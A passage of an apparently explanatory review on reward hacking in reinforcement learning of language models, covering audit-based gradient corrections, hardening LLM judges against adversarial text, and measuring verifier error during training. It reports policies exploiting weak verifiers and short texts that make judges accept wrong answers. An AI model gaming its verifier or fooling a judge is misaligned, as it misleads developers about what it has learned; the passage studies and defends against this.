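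The record also cannot show how to fix the problem. Two training runs could have identical records even if the right answers in one were hacks in the other, and vice versa. Any change to training that made hacks rarer in one run would then make right answers rarer in the other.

The proof does not rule out using outside knowledge to evaluate the answers. Gupta and Joshi report that an auditing agent flagged all six exploited runs in Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments even though it could not see the judge. The agent presumably had its own standard for a good answer.

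Moya and colleagues propose using audits, which reveal whether some of the accepted answers are truly right. Let h be the direction in which changing the weights makes the audited hacks more likely, and g the direction that raises the verifier's acceptance rate fastest. Their correction adds

−λ × [h − (h·g / g·g) × g]

to the usual update, where λ sets its strength. The subtraction inside the brackets removes the part of h that would affect the acceptance rate. For a small step, the acceptance rate therefore rises as it would have without the correction. Since every accepted answer is either right or a hack, any probability that the hacks lose goes to right answers. If the correction is strong enough, hacks become rarer and right answers more common.

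The researchers tested the correction on a small Qwen model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a wrong answer that would pass. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were right. With the correction, 97.2% were right when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

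This was a favourable test. Hacks made up 30% of the examples used to prepare the model, so audits found plenty of them, and the audit labels were always correct. If hacks made up only 1% of accepted answers, an audit of 100 answers would have a 37% chance of missing them all.

### Hardening the judge

When the verifier is a language model, developers can train it to resist known tricks. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that searched for short pieces of text that made a judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Averaged over ten runs, false positives during GRPO fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses that occurred without it across two datasets.

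But a new search found other text that made the hardened judges accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers. A policy that keeps training might find such text too, so developers may need to repeat the search during a run. The study also used only one pairing of policy and judge. In another study, training a judge to reject cut-off answers reduced its errors on known tricks to 0.1%, but nobody trained a policy against that judge.

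Only seven of the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Gupta and Joshi found no defence that had been shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors at once.

### What to measure during a run

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. This becomes harder as the model improves, because wrong answers become rarer. By El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, 1,082 right answers and 1,082 wrong ones are enough to estimate a J of 0.9 to within 10%, with 95% confidence. A model that is right 99% of the time would have to write about 108,000 answers to produce that many wrong ones.

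A smaller audit can still detect a spreading exploit. If 1% of accepted answers are hacks, a random sample of 300 accepted answers has a 95% chance of including at least one. Repeating the audit throughout the run would show whether the share is growing.

Gupta and Joshi also recommend tracking the true reward alongside the training reward. For example, an exact verifier or careful human graders could regularly score the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts. If the training reward rises while the true reward falls, the policy is probably exploiting the verifier, and the team can go back to the checkpoint with the highest true reward.

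Teams could also measure how much of each update comes from suspect data. In GRPO, they could recalculate the advantages for some groups using true rewards. If a group's only rejection was a mistake, the recalculated advantages would all be zero, so the group's entire contribution to the update came from the verifier's error.

In supervised training, a team could calculate the gradient from a doubtful source separately from the rest. A source can contribute a large share of the total gradient without being harmful, so the team should compare it with a random sample of trusted data of the same size. The team should also check whether an update using the doubtful source's gradient would raise the loss on trusted examples kept out of training.
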